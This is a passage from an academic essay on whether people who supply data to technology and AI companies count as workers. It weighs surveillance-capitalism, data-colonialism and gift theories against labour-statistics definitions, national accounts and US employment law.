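This last point is central to *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021), which gives a fuller account. Companies collect data mainly to learn how groups of people behave, and then apply what they learn to anyone who seems to belong to those groups. A lender might learn from its customers' records that people who frequently change jobs tend to repay late, and reject a new applicant for that reason. The applicant would be rejected even if the customers had sold their records willingly and for a good price. No contract between a user and a company can settle this, because the person harmed isn't a party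 to the contract.

Viljoen points out that advertising auctions already handle billions of tiny transactions, so she does not rely on the most obvious objection, that payments on that scale would be unworkable.

She proposes instead that data be governed democratically, so that the public decides what data to collect and for what purposes. Her examples include Barcelona, which set up a civic trust to manage the city's data, and groups of workers who collect their own records to document wage theft. She accepts that some collection would have to be compulsory, because a state that provides healthcare or housing has to know who needs them.

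Jonker's argument can serve as a reply to part of this. He too starts from the point that one person's data is worth almost nothing, and concludes that users must act together. He also agrees that individual ownership wouldn't help, because people would sell or give away their rights and end up in much the same position as now. A data union could bargain over how data is used as well as its price, for example by refusing to let an app sell location records to anyone. Viljoen accepts that democratic control might take the form of data labour governed by a workers' collective, but she asks why anyone would model a new system on labour laws that protect workers so poorly.

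The lender's applicant is still a problem for Jonker, because a union answers to its members. A union of people who play phone games might well take a good offer for their location data, just as a union at a chemical plant might win higher wages and leave the river polluted. Viljoen's approach could give outsiders a say, but voting wouldn't be enough, since ICE is an agency of an elected government and most of the people it was looking for couldn't vote. Those people would need rules like those Viljoen admires in the US census, which strictly limit what officials may do with the answers.

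## The view that data is taken from users or given by them

Several critics of technology companies say that data is taken from users, so they think neither "worker" nor "consumer" describes users correctly. The people whose phones turned up in ICE's database, for example, hadn't worked for the agency and weren't its customers. It seems more natural to say that somebody took their location data. But most people sign up for technology companies' services willingly, so the sociologists Fourcade and Kluttz, in *A Maussian bargain* (2020), compare the data to a return gift.

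### Behavioural surplus

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, gave the first view its best-known name, surveillance capitalism. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) traces it to Google's early years. The company kept records of searches and clicks, at first without much idea of what to do with them, then found they could improve its search engine. Users got the whole benefit as better results, which left Google with nothing to sell. When the dot-com boom ended and investors wanted revenue, Google began using the records to match advertisements to users. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

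Zuboff calls the data behind this growth behavioural surplus, meaning data beyond what a company needs to improve its products and services. Companies use it to predict what people will do and sell the predictions to advertisers and other businesses. Zuboff writes that users are "neither buyers nor sellers nor products", so she rejects the slogan that the user is the product. In her account, users are the source of the raw material.

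She has two reasons for not treating users as workers. First, surveillance capitalism lays claim to people's private experience, down to their conversations at breakfast, rather than to their work, as industrial capitalism did. Second, industrial companies depended on the public as employees and customers in a way that Google doesn't. General Motors had 735,000 employees in 1965 and needed ordinary people to buy its cars. Up to 2016, Google had never had more than 75,000 employees, and its real customers were advertisers.

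The comparison with General Motors is a good reason to think that users lack the power workers once had, but it isn't evidence that they don't work, because plenty of workers have no power. Later in 2019, New Labor Forum, which had published Zuboff's article, ran a piece with nearly the opposite diagnosis, arguing that people don't expect pay for their data because nobody recognises producing it as work.

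Zuboff's definition also fits AI training awkwardly. If a search engine learns from clicks by Joachims's method, the clicks improve the service people were using, so they aren't surplus. Zuboff describes that stage of Google's history without complaint. Programmers' choices that improve Cursor's suggestions aren't surplus either. But a company that collects someone's posts to train a chatbot doesn't improve the site where she posted them. Her posts therefore fit Zuboff's account much better than the searcher's clicks do, unless someone also uses those clicks to sell advertisements.

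Zuboff's distinction between using data to improve a service and using it to make money from users is also harder to apply to companies that sell AI directly. She can separate the two uses because in 2001 Google could improve its search engine without earning anything from it. Cursor charges for its product, so an improvement benefits both its customers and its revenue. The distinction therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether Cursor takes anything from its customers.

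### Srnicek's case against "free labour"

In *Platform Capitalism*, Nick Srnicek (2016) also treats data as a raw material, but he argues more directly against the idea of free labour, for which he cites Terranova. He studies platforms, which he defines as digital infrastructures that let groups such as searchers and advertisers interact. A company that owns a platform can record nearly everything that happens on it.

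His first complaint is that the free-labour account tends to treat all social life as work, so the word "work" no longer distinguishes anything. He adds that if capitalism had already captured everything people do, companies wouldn't need to spend so much on platforms to capture it. This is a fair objection to the broadest definitions, including Casilli's, but it is weaker against the view that only certain tasks, such as solving a CAPTCHA, are work.

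Srnicek also points out that users supply only part of the data Google collects. Google also gets data from sensors, credit records and the cars that photograph streets for its maps. That is true, but users who supply part of the data could still be workers, just as a factory can have both workers and machines.

The third argument relies on Marx's idea of labour. Competition forces a furniture factory to make chairs about as quickly as its rivals do, and a factory that takes twice as long will lose money. There is no such pressure on someone writing a message to a friend. Facebook wants people to spend more time on the site, but it has no reason to care how efficiently they write. Srnicek concludes that using a platform isn't labour "properly speaking", which he thinks also fits most people's hesitation to call chatting with friends work.

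This seems right about chatting, and people can see the difference without being Marxists. It is less convincing for reCAPTCHA, whose designers cared a good deal about how many people it took to confirm what a word was. Srnicek was writing mainly about advertising, where a company sells access to people and has little use for their skill.

He also argues, less convincingly, that if companies had found a vast new supply of unpaid labour, capitalism should have been thriving in 2016, when the world economy was stagnating. But an economy can stagnate for many reasons, and the profits of a few advertising companies were too small to settle the question.

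Srnicek argues that the company does the work, not its users. It has to build storage for the data, clean the records and put them into a standard format. Then a data scientist or a piece of software has to find patterns in them. Google sells advertisers a promise to show their advertisements to the right people, rather than the data itself.

A company has to store and process users' data before it can train on it, but that doesn't exclude users from the work. A company also has to store and process the boxes that an image labeller draws before it can train driving software on them, and people still consider the labeller to have worked.

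### Data doesn't lie about waiting for collection

Comparing data to timber or oil suggests that data exists before anyone collects it. Sadowski, in *When data is capital* (2019), objects to this and says that "data manufacturing" would be a better name than "data mining". Looking up a bus timetable produces no data unless a computer records the search. One company might record only the query, while another might also record how long the person hesitated before clicking, so the same search can produce different data.

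This objection applies less to Srnicek than the oil comparison suggests. He says that data requires recording, and he borrows Marx's definition of a raw material, which covers only things that someone has already worked on. Ore that miners have dug out is a raw material in this sense, but fish in the sea are not. Srnicek treats users' activities as the natural source, like the seam in a mine, and the recorded data as the ore.

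The objection weakens the idea of theft more. If the company makes the data, it can't have stolen the data from someone who never had it. But people can legitimately complain about things that others make. A photographer who takes a stranger's picture in the street has made the picture, and the stranger did no work for it but may still object to seeing it on an advertising poster. The searcher is in much the same position.

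Someone who posts text online isn't an AI worker, because she wrote it before any AI company copied it. Calling her text "raw material" understates what she did, and the company can't claim to have made it. A CAPTCHA answer is different, since it exists only because somebody looked at a picture and made a judgement.

### Data as capital and as a colony

Sadowski proposes that data is a form of capital. He thinks other writers have argued over whether data is a raw material, as Srnicek holds, or something that people's "digital labour" produces for sale. Both descriptions assume that companies want data to use it up or sell it. Sadowski observes that they often collect it with no particular use in mind, much as an investor accumulates money to make more money. He cites a 2017 talk in which Andrew Ng, who had held senior AI posts at Google and Baidu, said that large companies sometimes launch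 products "not for the revenue, but for the data".

This explains fairly well why companies want so much data, but it explains little about what users are doing. Sadowski never denies that users work, and later in the same article he complains that companies pay little or nothing for people's "digital labour". He sets the question of labour aside because he is interested in why companies accumulate data, and his account is compatible with users being workers or not.

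The communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compare the collection of user data to colonialism. In *Data Colonialism* they argue that data, unlike oil, is not found in nature, and that companies have to arrange daily life to produce a stream of it. They call these arrangements data relations. Historical colonisers treated land and people as theirs to use, and Couldry and Mejias think companies now treat everyday life the same way.

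They don't call this labour because, as the magazine Horizons reports them saying at a conference in Zurich, data colonialism depends on "the appropriation of human life through data" rather than on extracting natural resources or labour. A company can profit from a record of someone's life even when that person isn't producing anything. Casilli's example of a sleeper whose watch measures a heartbeat all night fits this view easily, but is hard to explain for anyone who wants to call users workers.

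Colonisers took enormous amounts of labour along with land, so the history doesn't support a clean separation between the two. Colonialism also involved violence on a scale that has no equivalent in how search engines collect data. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) accept that the means and intensity have changed but say that the underlying drive to acquire resources hasn't. This is a claim about companies' motives, so it could be true even if most users are content.

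### How a gift creates a debt

Most of these writers struggle to explain why people join so readily. Fourcade and Kluttz turn to *The Gift*, a 1925 essay by the French scholar Marcel Mauss. Using reports from places as far apart as Siberia and Polynesia, Mauss found that people in many societies exchanged presents that seemed voluntary but were obligatory.

In *The Imperfect Promise of The Gift*, Fourcade (2020) explains Mauss's three duties: to give, to accept gifts, and to give something back. Turning down a gift could come close to a declaration of war. Accepting one put the receiver in debt, and a receiver who could never repay it became the giver's inferior. The same thing still happens on a small scale. A student told Fourcade that her mother declined certain dinner invitations because "then you would have to return them."

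The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu added that the delay between gift and return is important. A guest who paid for the meal before leaving would insult the host by turning the evening into a purchase. If the guest invites the host back a month later, both can treat the two dinners as generosity, and neither has to mention that one led to the other, though both know it.

### The Maussian bargain

Fourcade and Kluttz say that free digital services work somewhat like this. A company offers search, email or maps, or a friend sends an invitation to join a social network. People accept, often gladly, and from then on the company collects data about them. Fourcade and Kluttz don't think these gifts are sincere. They call them pseudo-gifts, and say that if this is robbery, the robber wears a velvet glove. They use the word "bargain" because the company expects something in return, though users may not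 notice the trade or may think they got a very good deal.

Companies that offer free services don't say how much data would be enough, and this vagueness works in their favour. In a shop, by contrast, a customer who has paid the stated price owes nothing more. Fourcade and Kluttz interviewed a man they call Max Buck, who had co-founded a start-up that gave users other people's contact details if they shared their own. He said its terms of service were broad enough to let it collect anything in the signatures of users' emails. The start-up was already storing this material, although "we don't know how to utilize it yet".

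An investor had told Buck that records of what people bought were the most valuable data. Buck thought the terms would also allow the company to search inboxes for Amazon purchases, but he worried about what would happen when users found out. His fear of a scandal seems to have protected users more than the terms did.

Leaving the price out has other advantages for a company. Start-ups rarely have much cash to pay people, and one person's data is hard to value. Regulators also find it harder to make a case for abuse of market power when there is no price to examine.

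Users also give to each other. People post photographs for their friends, the friends reply, and the company that runs the site records all of it. A woman who has never felt she owed Facebook anything may feel she owes her cousin a comment on his wedding pictures. This is the most persuasive part of the theory, because the obligation is real and she can't easily meet it elsewhere if the whole family is on Facebook.

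It is much harder to describe people who use a search engine as repaying a gift. Hardly anyone clicks on a result as a favour to the search engine, which records the click whether or not the person feels grateful. In Mauss's examples, people who receive a present have to decide to return it and can disgrace themselves by failing to. Fourcade and Kluttz are aware of this difference, and say that the obligation to repay is built into the digital gift. But people fulfil this obligation automatically, without knowing about it, so it is hardly an obligation.

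### What the evidence covers

Fourcade and Kluttz interviewed 23 people, for an average of an hour and forty minutes each, and spent more than 55 hours observing 13 industry and academic events between April 2015 and February 2018. The interviewees included company founders, software engineers, privacy specialists, journalists and lawyers, all of whom worked or had worked in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fourcade and Kluttz found them through professional contacts and then through referrals from other interviewees.

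The interviewees are well placed to explain how companies design a free service, and remarks like Buck's would be unlikely to appear in a published statement. But none of them spoke as an ordinary user, so the interviews can show that founders think in terms of "give-to-get", Buck's phrase, but not whether users feel indebted. Fourcade and Kluttz rely on other people's research and on the theory itself for that.

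They also used archived web pages to trace the terms that Facebook and MySpace had set for outside developers since the companies began. Facebook's early terms were loose because it badly needed developers to make the site more attractive. From 2007, makers of free apps could collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. One interviewee remembered that SuperPoke, a popular little app for sending friends different kinds of "poke", got access to a great deal of information about them.

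Facebook considered charging developers for this access and decided against it. In a November 2012 email, which the British Parliament later published, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that letting people share things through other companies' apps might be good for the world but was "not good for us unless people also share back to Facebook". He explicitly expected a return, and the email is better evidence than an interview because it records what he thought at the time. But it concerns Facebook's dealings with developers, who knew far more about the arrangement than users did.

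### Free materials and free labour

Fourcade and Kluttz's paper on the gift theory divides what users give into "free materials" and "free labor", and says that in the second case users "perform a labor". The theory therefore may not settle whether users are workers, even though a person who returns a favour isn't doing a job. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite the paper in the footnote that classes users as consumers, and Nedzhvetskaya had worked on the paper as a research assistant.

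Free materials include contacts, photographs and locations. The founder of a business intelligence company said he hoped to have tens of millions of professionals using his product for free and "providing the data", which he would sell to large firms. Free labour covers tasks that help the product work, such as tagging photographs, correcting a translation or identifying objects in a CAPTCHA. Another founder had his app ask new users a few questions about their tastes so that the company could classify them.

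Under this division, CAPTCHA solvers give labour, and so do chatbot users who pick the better of two answers. Searchers would seem to give only materials. However, Fourcade and Kluttz also say that people produce something of value "simply by trafficking and navigating" free sites, and they count this as labour too. Searchers would then give labour as well, which makes the division much less useful. It would be clearer to reserve "free labour" for tasks that the company asks users to do. Those tasks would still be work if they were called gifts, just as housework done out of love is still work.

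### Gifts that lead to a sale

The social theorist Dave Elder-Vass studies gifts as part of the economy. *Profit and Gift in the Digital Economy* (2016) argues that both Marxists and mainstream economists overlook large parts of the economy because they assume that nearly all of it runs on capitalist production or on markets. His paper *An economy of practices* (2016) notes that feminists had already made this criticism about the household. His clearest digital example is Wikipedia, which volunteers write and readers pay nothing to use.

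Google is a hybrid that gives services away and relies on them to sell advertising. Elder-Vass calls such presents inducement gifts because the giver hopes they will lead to a sale. The practice is much older than the internet. In the early twentieth century, people could get free recipe books that taught them how to use Jell-O.

The cook who received the recipe book was supposed to buy the Jell-O, which made her an ordinary customer, but someone who uses Google's search engine may never buy anything from Google. The gift of search instead allows Google to sell to an advertiser. Elder-Vass's chapter *Does Google give gifts?* uses the suitably cautious phrase "gifts – or something like gifts".

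He treats Facebook and YouTube separately because they depend on content that users contribute without pay, so the more important gift goes from the user to the company. The distinction is useful for AI because someone who posts has given other people something that an AI company can use, while someone who searches has mostly received something. It also allows that unpaid activity can be productive without being a hidden form of employment.

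The sociologist Jens Beckert (2017) found the studies of individual companies fully convincing, but thought that they and the book's general theory didn't support each other well. The distinction between Google and YouTube doesn't seem to need the theory, since one can accept the distinction and still be unsure whether the whole economy is a mixture of gifts and markets.

### Whether users agree

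The two accounts disagree most sharply about consent. Zuboff says that Google hid what it was doing because it was taking things from users without asking. She cites a 2009 survey in which between 73% and 86% of Americans rejected targeted advertising once they learned how companies gathered the data for it. In another, from 2015, 91% disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for collecting their information "without my knowing".

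People are likely to disagree with that wording, since few would endorse anything done without their knowledge. The same survey included a question about improved services, which are closer to what users of a free product get, and only 55% disagreed that the exchange was fair. Opinion seems divided on the exchange itself, though most people appear to oppose secrecy.

Clicking "agree" doesn't prove much about whether users consent. Sadowski calls it acquiescence, because users can't negotiate the terms and lose access if they refuse. He cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person comes across in a year would take 76 eight-hour days. He says that taking anything without consent is theft, including information. The charge of theft goes too far when a user roughly understands what a free service collects and would sign up again. It is much more plausible against companies such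 as data brokers, which trade in information about people who may never have heard of them.

When one person gives data, they can also let someone take data from other people. About 270,000 people installed the personality test behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and through them its developer obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Those who installed it had agreed to something, however hastily, but their friends hadn't, so it makes little sense to say that the friends were returning a favour. Viljoen's worry about people whom nobody asked applies directly to them.

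### Whether users owe anything

Zuboff sees no reciprocity between companies and users while Fourcade and Kluttz see it everywhere, partly because they are talking about different obligations. Zuboff means that a company that doesn't need people as employees or customers has no reason to look after them. Fourcade and Kluttz mean that users keep repaying the company. The same user could be repaying a company that has no reason to look after them.

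If users felt indebted, some should keep supplying data when they could stop without losing anything. We can't test this with GitHub's opt-out for Copilot, because the company trains on users' code by default, and programmers who don't opt out may be grateful or may never have looked at the settings.

Fourcade and Kluttz themselves report a study in which the share of Facebook profiles publicly showing details such as a hometown or favourite films doubled between 2009 and 2010. Facebook had made those details public by default. Default settings seem to explain most of what people give to companies better than gratitude does, although gratitude and politeness may explain a lot of what they give to their friends.

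### Limits, payment and clearer terms

If companies take data that isn't theirs, the natural remedy is to stop them. Zuboff wants people to organise as users, as earlier generations organised as workers and customers, and to press for laws that restrain surveillance capitalism or even ban it. Couldry and Mejias call for a new legal and regulatory order. Sadowski suggests limits on what companies may collect, how much they may hold and where they may send it, modelled on the controls some governments place on the movement of money. Srnicek is more pessimistic about asking companies to respect privacy, because collecting data is how they compete.

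These proposals don't require anyone to decide whether users work. They would also protect people whom a wage for data would miss, such as the friends of those who installed the personality test. However, a limit strict enough to stop a search engine from learning from clicks would probably make its results worse for searchers, and Zuboff doesn't object to that use of clicks.

Fourcade and Kluttz are wary of paying people for their data, even though a stated price would replace the vague debt described in the gift account. They draw on Karl Polanyi's idea that workers had to go hungry before they saw their labour as something to sell. They think people have similarly come to feel cheated of their data and so want to sell it, which would bring the market further into their lives. This is a reason for unease about payment, but it won't persuade someone who needs the money and whose data is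 already traded by companies.

A more modest remedy would be to make companies say specifically what they want the data for and ask again when that changes. Fourcade and Kluttz cite an article whose title proposes expiry dates for consent. A rule like that would have required Buck's company to delete the email signatures or explain why it was keeping them. It would come too late for data already used to train a model.

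The view that users give their data isn't much help where people can't refuse. Fourcade and Kluttz think coercion is most obvious at work, and give the example of staff who answer customers' questions and discover that their conversations are training the AI that may replace them. Those employees haven't given the company their data as a gift. They are already workers, and can take the matter up with their employer or union.

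## Whether using a product counts as work

All four positions assume something about what work is, but their supporters rarely state a test for it. Three tests are worth comparing. Under the intention test, an activity is work if the person means to produce something for somebody else. Under the effort test, it is work if it takes exertion or skill. Under the delegation test, it is work if the person could hire someone else to do it. An image labeller passes all three, but most users pass one and fail another.

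### Cooking dinner and eating it

The delegation test comes from the study of housework. In *Economics of Household Production* (1934), the American economist Margaret Reid wanted to work out what families produce at home, where no wage or price shows that anyone has produced anything. She counted an unpaid activity as production if the household could have paid someone else to do it, which includes cooking dinner but not eating it.

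Under this test, it doesn't matter whether people enjoy an activity or earn money from it. This appeals to those who think users are working, since users are unpaid and often enjoy themselves. But Reid designed the test for things people do for their own household. Looking up a bus timetable passes because an assistant could do it for the user, but this shows only that she has done something useful for herself, not whether she has also done something for the search company.

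### How labour statisticians define work

National statistical offices follow standards set by the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which meets under the ILO. Its *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013) defines work as any activity people perform to produce goods or provide services, for others or for themselves. It excludes begging and stealing, which produce nothing, and self-care such as washing. It also excludes activities that another person can't do on one's behalf, such as sleeping, learning and recreation. This last exclusion is essentially Reid's test.

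The statisticians divide work into five forms. Own-use production is work for one's own household, and employment is work for others in return for pay or profit. Unpaid trainees work for others to gain experience, while volunteers work for others without pay or compulsion. The fifth form covers other work, such as court-ordered unpaid work.

Pay therefore determines which form of work someone is doing, not whether they are working. This is a problem for Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, who exclude users because companies reimburse them only with access to a product. The resolution accepts pay in kind as pay. If supplying data were a service to the company, users would be working either way, as employees if access was their pay and as volunteers if it wasn't. Excluding users therefore requires arguing that they aren't providing a service.

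That argument is fairly easy to make for the searcher. The statisticians decide whether something is for one's own use by asking what the person mainly meant it for, so their method also includes an intention test. Planning a trip to take a grandmother to hospital probably belongs with the care and transport of family members, which they list as own-use services, so the searcher may be working after all, but for her family.

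CAPTCHAs are harder to classify. Someone who transcribes a word for a company without pay looks like a volunteer, since the resolution allows people to volunteer for businesses as well as charities. Being locked out of a website wouldn't make the task compulsory, because only a civil, legal or administrative requirement does that. However, the statisticians count people as volunteers only if they volunteer for at least an hour in four weeks or a month. Von Ahn and colleagues found that the early word puzzles took 13 seconds each, so reaching an hour would take about 277 CAPTCHAs, or roughly ten a day. This counting rule doesn't mean that shorter tasks aren't work, but it would keep nearly every CAPTCHA solver out of the figures.

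Someone who moderates an online community every evening would get in easily. (A later conference refined the definitions of own-use services and volunteer work, but the United Nations (2025) describes the changes as relatively limited.)

### Who produces the data

The System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating gross domestic product (GDP), covers data more directly. The 2008 edition treated databases as produced assets but excluded the information in them, which the 2025 edition includes. Under the new definition, data is information content that someone produces by observing phenomena and recording, organising and storing these observations in digital form, provided it brings an economic benefit when used in production (Singh, 2025).

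When statisticians call data "produced", they mean produced by the company, so the term doesn't support the view that users are producers. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft of the new edition's chapter on digitalisation, values data that a company makes for itself by what the company spends on planning, collecting and recording it. An engineer who writes software to log users' clicks contributes to production under this approach, but the users are among the phenomena that the software observes.

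Statisticians argued about how to treat these observed facts. According to a 2021 United Nations working paper, they still agreed that the facts don't result from a production process, but not on how to record payments for them. A guidance note on recording data says the facts may resemble assets but leaves them out "for pragmatic reasons". So the boundary partly reflects what statisticians can measure.

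When an app does pay people to let it track them, the draft chapter counts the payment as rent, because agreeing to be tracked isn't a service. The category is slightly awkward, since rent normally means payment for the use of an asset that nobody produced, such as land, and the draft adds that a person's right to privacy isn't an asset of that kind. If the company instead pays users to take specific actions that help it collect or record the data, those users do supply a service, but the drafters thought such cases too rare to separate out.

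The distinction between permitting and doing is also useful outside the accounts, where it separates letting a phone record one's location from typing out a blurred word. But the accounts apply it only to people who receive money, so it doesn't make unpaid CAPTCHA solving count as production.

The drafters treat posts similarly. If someone earns advertising money from her videos, she can count as a small business in the accounts. If she earns nothing, the drafters assume she made the videos for leisure, which puts them outside the production boundary. The platform may gain users and data from her videos, but the drafters call this a positive externality, meaning a benefit that someone receives without a transaction. In the same way, a beekeeper whose bees improve a neighbour's apple crop benefits the neighbour without working in the orchard.

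The assumption about leisure is crude. Someone who runs a Facebook support group is unpaid, but she may not be calming quarrels at midnight for fun. The draft also places volunteers who write public wikis outside the boundary, although the labour statisticians regard volunteering as work and place some of it inside the boundary.

GDP was never meant to include all work. It leaves out cooking and childcare at home, which labour statisticians call work, so its omission of searching and posting is weak evidence that users don't work. The draft gives better evidence when it explains that it leaves out these activities because being observed isn't a way of producing anything.

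### Recording a barter

The standard accounts don't record a swap of data for free services. They assume that households pay for a free search engine indirectly, when they buy products such as soap whose prices include the cost of advertising. The draft chapter allows countries to publish an optional account alongside the main figures. In that account, users' content counts as a service to the platform, made with the help of the platform's free services.

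Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2017), in *Measuring the “Free” Digital Economy Within the GDP and Productivity Accounts*, developed an experimental method for bringing free content into GDP itself. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, extended it to chatbots. They treat free content as one side of a barter. On the other side, users supply "user services" by looking at advertisements and giving up personal data. The two sides are equal by definition:

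$$P_S Q_S = P_U Q_U \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{adjusted GDP} = \text{GDP} + P_S Q_S$$

*P* stands for price and *Q* for quantity. The subscript *S* marks the free services that households receive, and *U* marks the user services they provide in return.

Suppose a search company sells $100 of advertising to the soap maker. The method values the free searches at what they cost to provide, which it takes to be $100 as well. If businesses do $30 of the searching, that $30 is an input to what they make and adds nothing to GDP directly. Households receive the other $70, so GDP rises by $70. On the income side, households earn $70 for their user services, which the company pays in searches.

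The 2017 paper put American growth between 2005 and 2015 at 1.53% a year with free content included, compared with the official 1.42%. The 2026 paper treats the free version of a chatbot as marketing for the paid version and adds the cost of providing it.

This is a proposal by individual economists. Two of them work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, but the paper doesn't necessarily represent the bureau's views. They point out that the national accounts already estimate values for other transactions without a price, such as the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, and that user services rely heavily on labour. Because the company doesn't employ the household, they treat the household as a small unincorporated business. The searcher would be closer to a self-employed window cleaner than to the search company's staff.

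The method also can't show that users do anything, because it sets the value of their services equal to the value of what they receive. Like Jhally and Livant's arithmetic for television, it gives full credit to a viewer who ignores every advertisement. The proposal does show that accounts can consistently treat users as producers, but statisticians still have to choose whether to treat them that way, because bookkeeping rules allow either choice.

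Posting content is a separate matter from using a product. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that users created $407 billion of content in the United States in 2025, but they call creating it an amateur activity outside the traditional scope of GDP.

### The tests applied to the six cases

The six people come out differently under each test:

| Person | Do they mean to produce something for someone else? | Does supplying the data take effort? | Could someone else do it? |
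|---|---|---|---|
| Image labeller | Yes, labels for a client | Yes | Yes |
| Rideshare driver | Yes, but a ride and not data | The driving does, but the recording adds nothing | Yes, another driver's trips would do |
| CAPTCHA solver | They mean to pass the website's test, and mostly not to label anything | A few seconds' worth | Yes, anyone who can see the puzzle |
| Chatbot user | Sometimes, if they want to improve the chatbot | Very little | Partly; a paid rater can judge accuracy but not what this user likes |
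| Searcher | No | None beyond the search itself | Someone else could search, but couldn't reveal the searcher's own interests |
| Poster | Yes, for readers but not for an AI company | Often a lot to write the post, and none to supply it for training | Partly; a hired writer could explain how to fix a brake, but couldn't have her opinions |

Only the image labeller clearly passes every test. The CAPTCHA solver does best on the delegation test and badly on the intention test. The poster may put in hours of effort, but she does badly on delegation if only she could have written the post.

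Producing the most personal data seems not to count as work if work must be something a person can delegate. If a woman lends her phone to a courier for the day, the company records the courier's movements instead of hers. She also cannot pay a friend to supply data about her taste in films by choosing what to watch, because the choices would reflect the friend's taste. Producing these records resembles sleep and recreation, which labour statisticians do not count as work because nobody can do them for someone else.

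A company training an AI system seldom needs this particular woman's movements. Training a model to predict traffic takes thousands of journeys, and her neighbour's would do just as well as hers. An advertiser who wants to sell her running shoes does need data about her, which nobody else can supply. Delegation is therefore a more convincing reason to exclude her when the company is aiming advertisements at her than when it is training a model.

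Effort is central to the everyday idea of work that Jonker describes, but it appears in neither the labour statisticians' definition nor the national accounts. Leaving it out makes sense, because a hard crossword takes more effort than an hour as a night watchman, yet only the watchman is working. Small efforts can also add up to a job, as they did when the early word puzzles split the typists' work among millions of strangers. Effort helps explain why nobody feels that solving a CAPTCHA is work, but it is a weaker guide to whether it is.

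Intention is a better test of whether an activity counts as work, provided it isn't too demanding. If people had to intend to build AI, many paid data workers wouldn't count as workers. One former content moderator was plainly working, with a contract and a wage, but didn't realise that her work was training an AI system. It should be enough that someone intends to do a task for somebody else, whatever the other party does with the result.

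### Active and passive contributors

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed the moderator, whom they call Fiona, and eleven other people for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered how these researchers, developers, activists and data workers took part in AI.

Several interviewees made their own distinction between "active" and "passive" contribution. Scott called his work building AI tools for other developers active. He called putting code online, where companies can train on it, passive because all he does is make the code public. Many interviewees used "active" for people who knowingly contribute, label or moderate data for AI, including volunteers who write for Wikipedia. Falen, a clinician hired by a company to label mental health material, was pleased to be "helping train the machines".

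The distinction depends on intention rather than effort. Writing good code is hard, and Scott presumably worked just as carefully on the code he published as on the tools, but he supplied the published code to an AI company passively. Programming or blogging can therefore be work without being work on AI.

Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, fits neither side. She knows that companies train language models on the platform she moderates and wishes they didn't, but she could stop contributing only by leaving a community she cares about. She called herself a "reluctant participant". Her moderating would count as volunteer work under the 2013 resolution if she did an hour of it a month. But she moderates for the community and puts up with the training, which shows that people can know their work helps to train AI without doing it for that purpose.

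Twelve people are too few to show how common these views are. Ajmani and colleagues recruited them through researchers' chat groups, activists' mailing lists and moderators' forums, and accepted only people who had taken part in AI as researchers, developers, advocates or data contributors in the previous two years. They had thought about AI much more than most users have. If even they described publishing code as passive, someone looking up a bus timetable seems unlikely to describe that as active. But people can fail to recognise their own work as work, as the history of housework shows, so these descriptions don't settle whether using a product is work.

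### Models, research subjects and carers

A defender of users' labour can reply that plenty of recognised workers would fail these tests. An artist's model is paid partly for her face, which took no effort and which nobody else has. A volunteer in a drug trial contributes her body's reaction to a pill, which she can't intend and nobody else can have for her. Much of what a carer gives a frightened child is her presence. If these people are working, a contribution can be personal or unintended and still come from work.

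This is a good reply to anyone who would exclude data just because it is personal. It also shows that the delegation test is ambiguous. A painter can't hire someone else to have this model's face, but he can hire another model and paint a different picture. The drug company can likewise recruit another patient. Both the model and the patient pass if the test is whether someone else could fill the role, but fail if it is whether someone else could supply the identical thing. Nearly all users also pass the first version, so it does little to distinguish them from workers.

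Intention can still help distinguish work from using a product. A painter's model arrives at a set time and holds a pose because the painter asked her to. A patient in a drug trial takes the pill on schedule and comes back for blood tests. Even the people Ajmani and colleagues interviewed set aside an hour at the researchers' request, for a $25 gift card, which could arguably be called a very small job. In each case, the unintended contribution is part of something the person deliberately does for someone else.

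A chatbot user who compares two answers is in a similar position, because the company asked for the comparison and the user agreed to make it. The same is true of someone who solves a CAPTCHA, though they agree somewhat reluctantly. Someone using a search engine is in a different position, because they don't set out to do anything for the search company.

A parent who sleeps lightly in case the baby wakes is still looking after the baby, even though the labour statisticians give sleeping as an example of something that isn't work. The reply can therefore cover some sleepers, but not Casilli's sleeper with the heart-rate watch, who isn't looking after anyone.

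## Whether companies direct users as employers direct staff

Posing for a painter is a job largely because the painter controls what the model does, and employment law also gives control a lot of weight. Courts deciding whether someone is an employee ask how far another party directs what the person does, whether the person expects pay, and whether the person depends on that party for a living. The tests vary between countries. The lawsuits most relevant to users come from the United States, where the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets the federal minimum wage.

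### Wages in the form of food and shelter

Under that law, people can be employees without receiving a cash wage or even wanting one. The US Supreme Court's *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation et al. v. Secretary of Labor* (1985) concerned a religious charity funded mainly by its businesses, including hog farms, petrol stations and a motel. In 1977 the Secretary of Labor sued over about 300 of the "associates" who staffed them. Most had been drug addicts, criminals or destitute before the charity took them in. They received food, clothing and housing but no cash, and those who testified insisted that they were volunteers doing religious work.

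The Court ruled unanimously that the associates were employees. It looked at the "economic reality" of the arrangement, regardless of what they called themselves. The associates expected the foundation to provide for them and depended on it entirely for long periods, so their food and shelter were wages in another form. The Court also considered the foundation's competitors. A motel that pays its staff less than the minimum wage can undercut one that pays it, and Congress had passed the law partly to prevent that.

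This ruling helps those who regard users as unpaid workers, because it means people can count as workers even if they are paid in kind or think of themselves as volunteers. The point about competitors also applies to users, since a company whose visitors label pictures for nothing has an advantage over one that pays image labellers.

But the Court also repeated a limit from a 1947 case about trainee railway brakemen, who did some real work under close supervision during a course of seven or eight days. The railway paid them four dollars for each day of the course, but only if it later hired them. The Court held that they weren't employees, despite the close supervision, because they didn't expect to be paid and the railway gained no immediate advantage from what they did.

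The law also leaves out anyone who, without expecting pay, works "solely for his personal purpose or pleasure" in an activity that others run for profit. That describes the searcher well, if searching is work at all. It fits the CAPTCHA solver less well, because a company that collects transcribed words gains something immediately.

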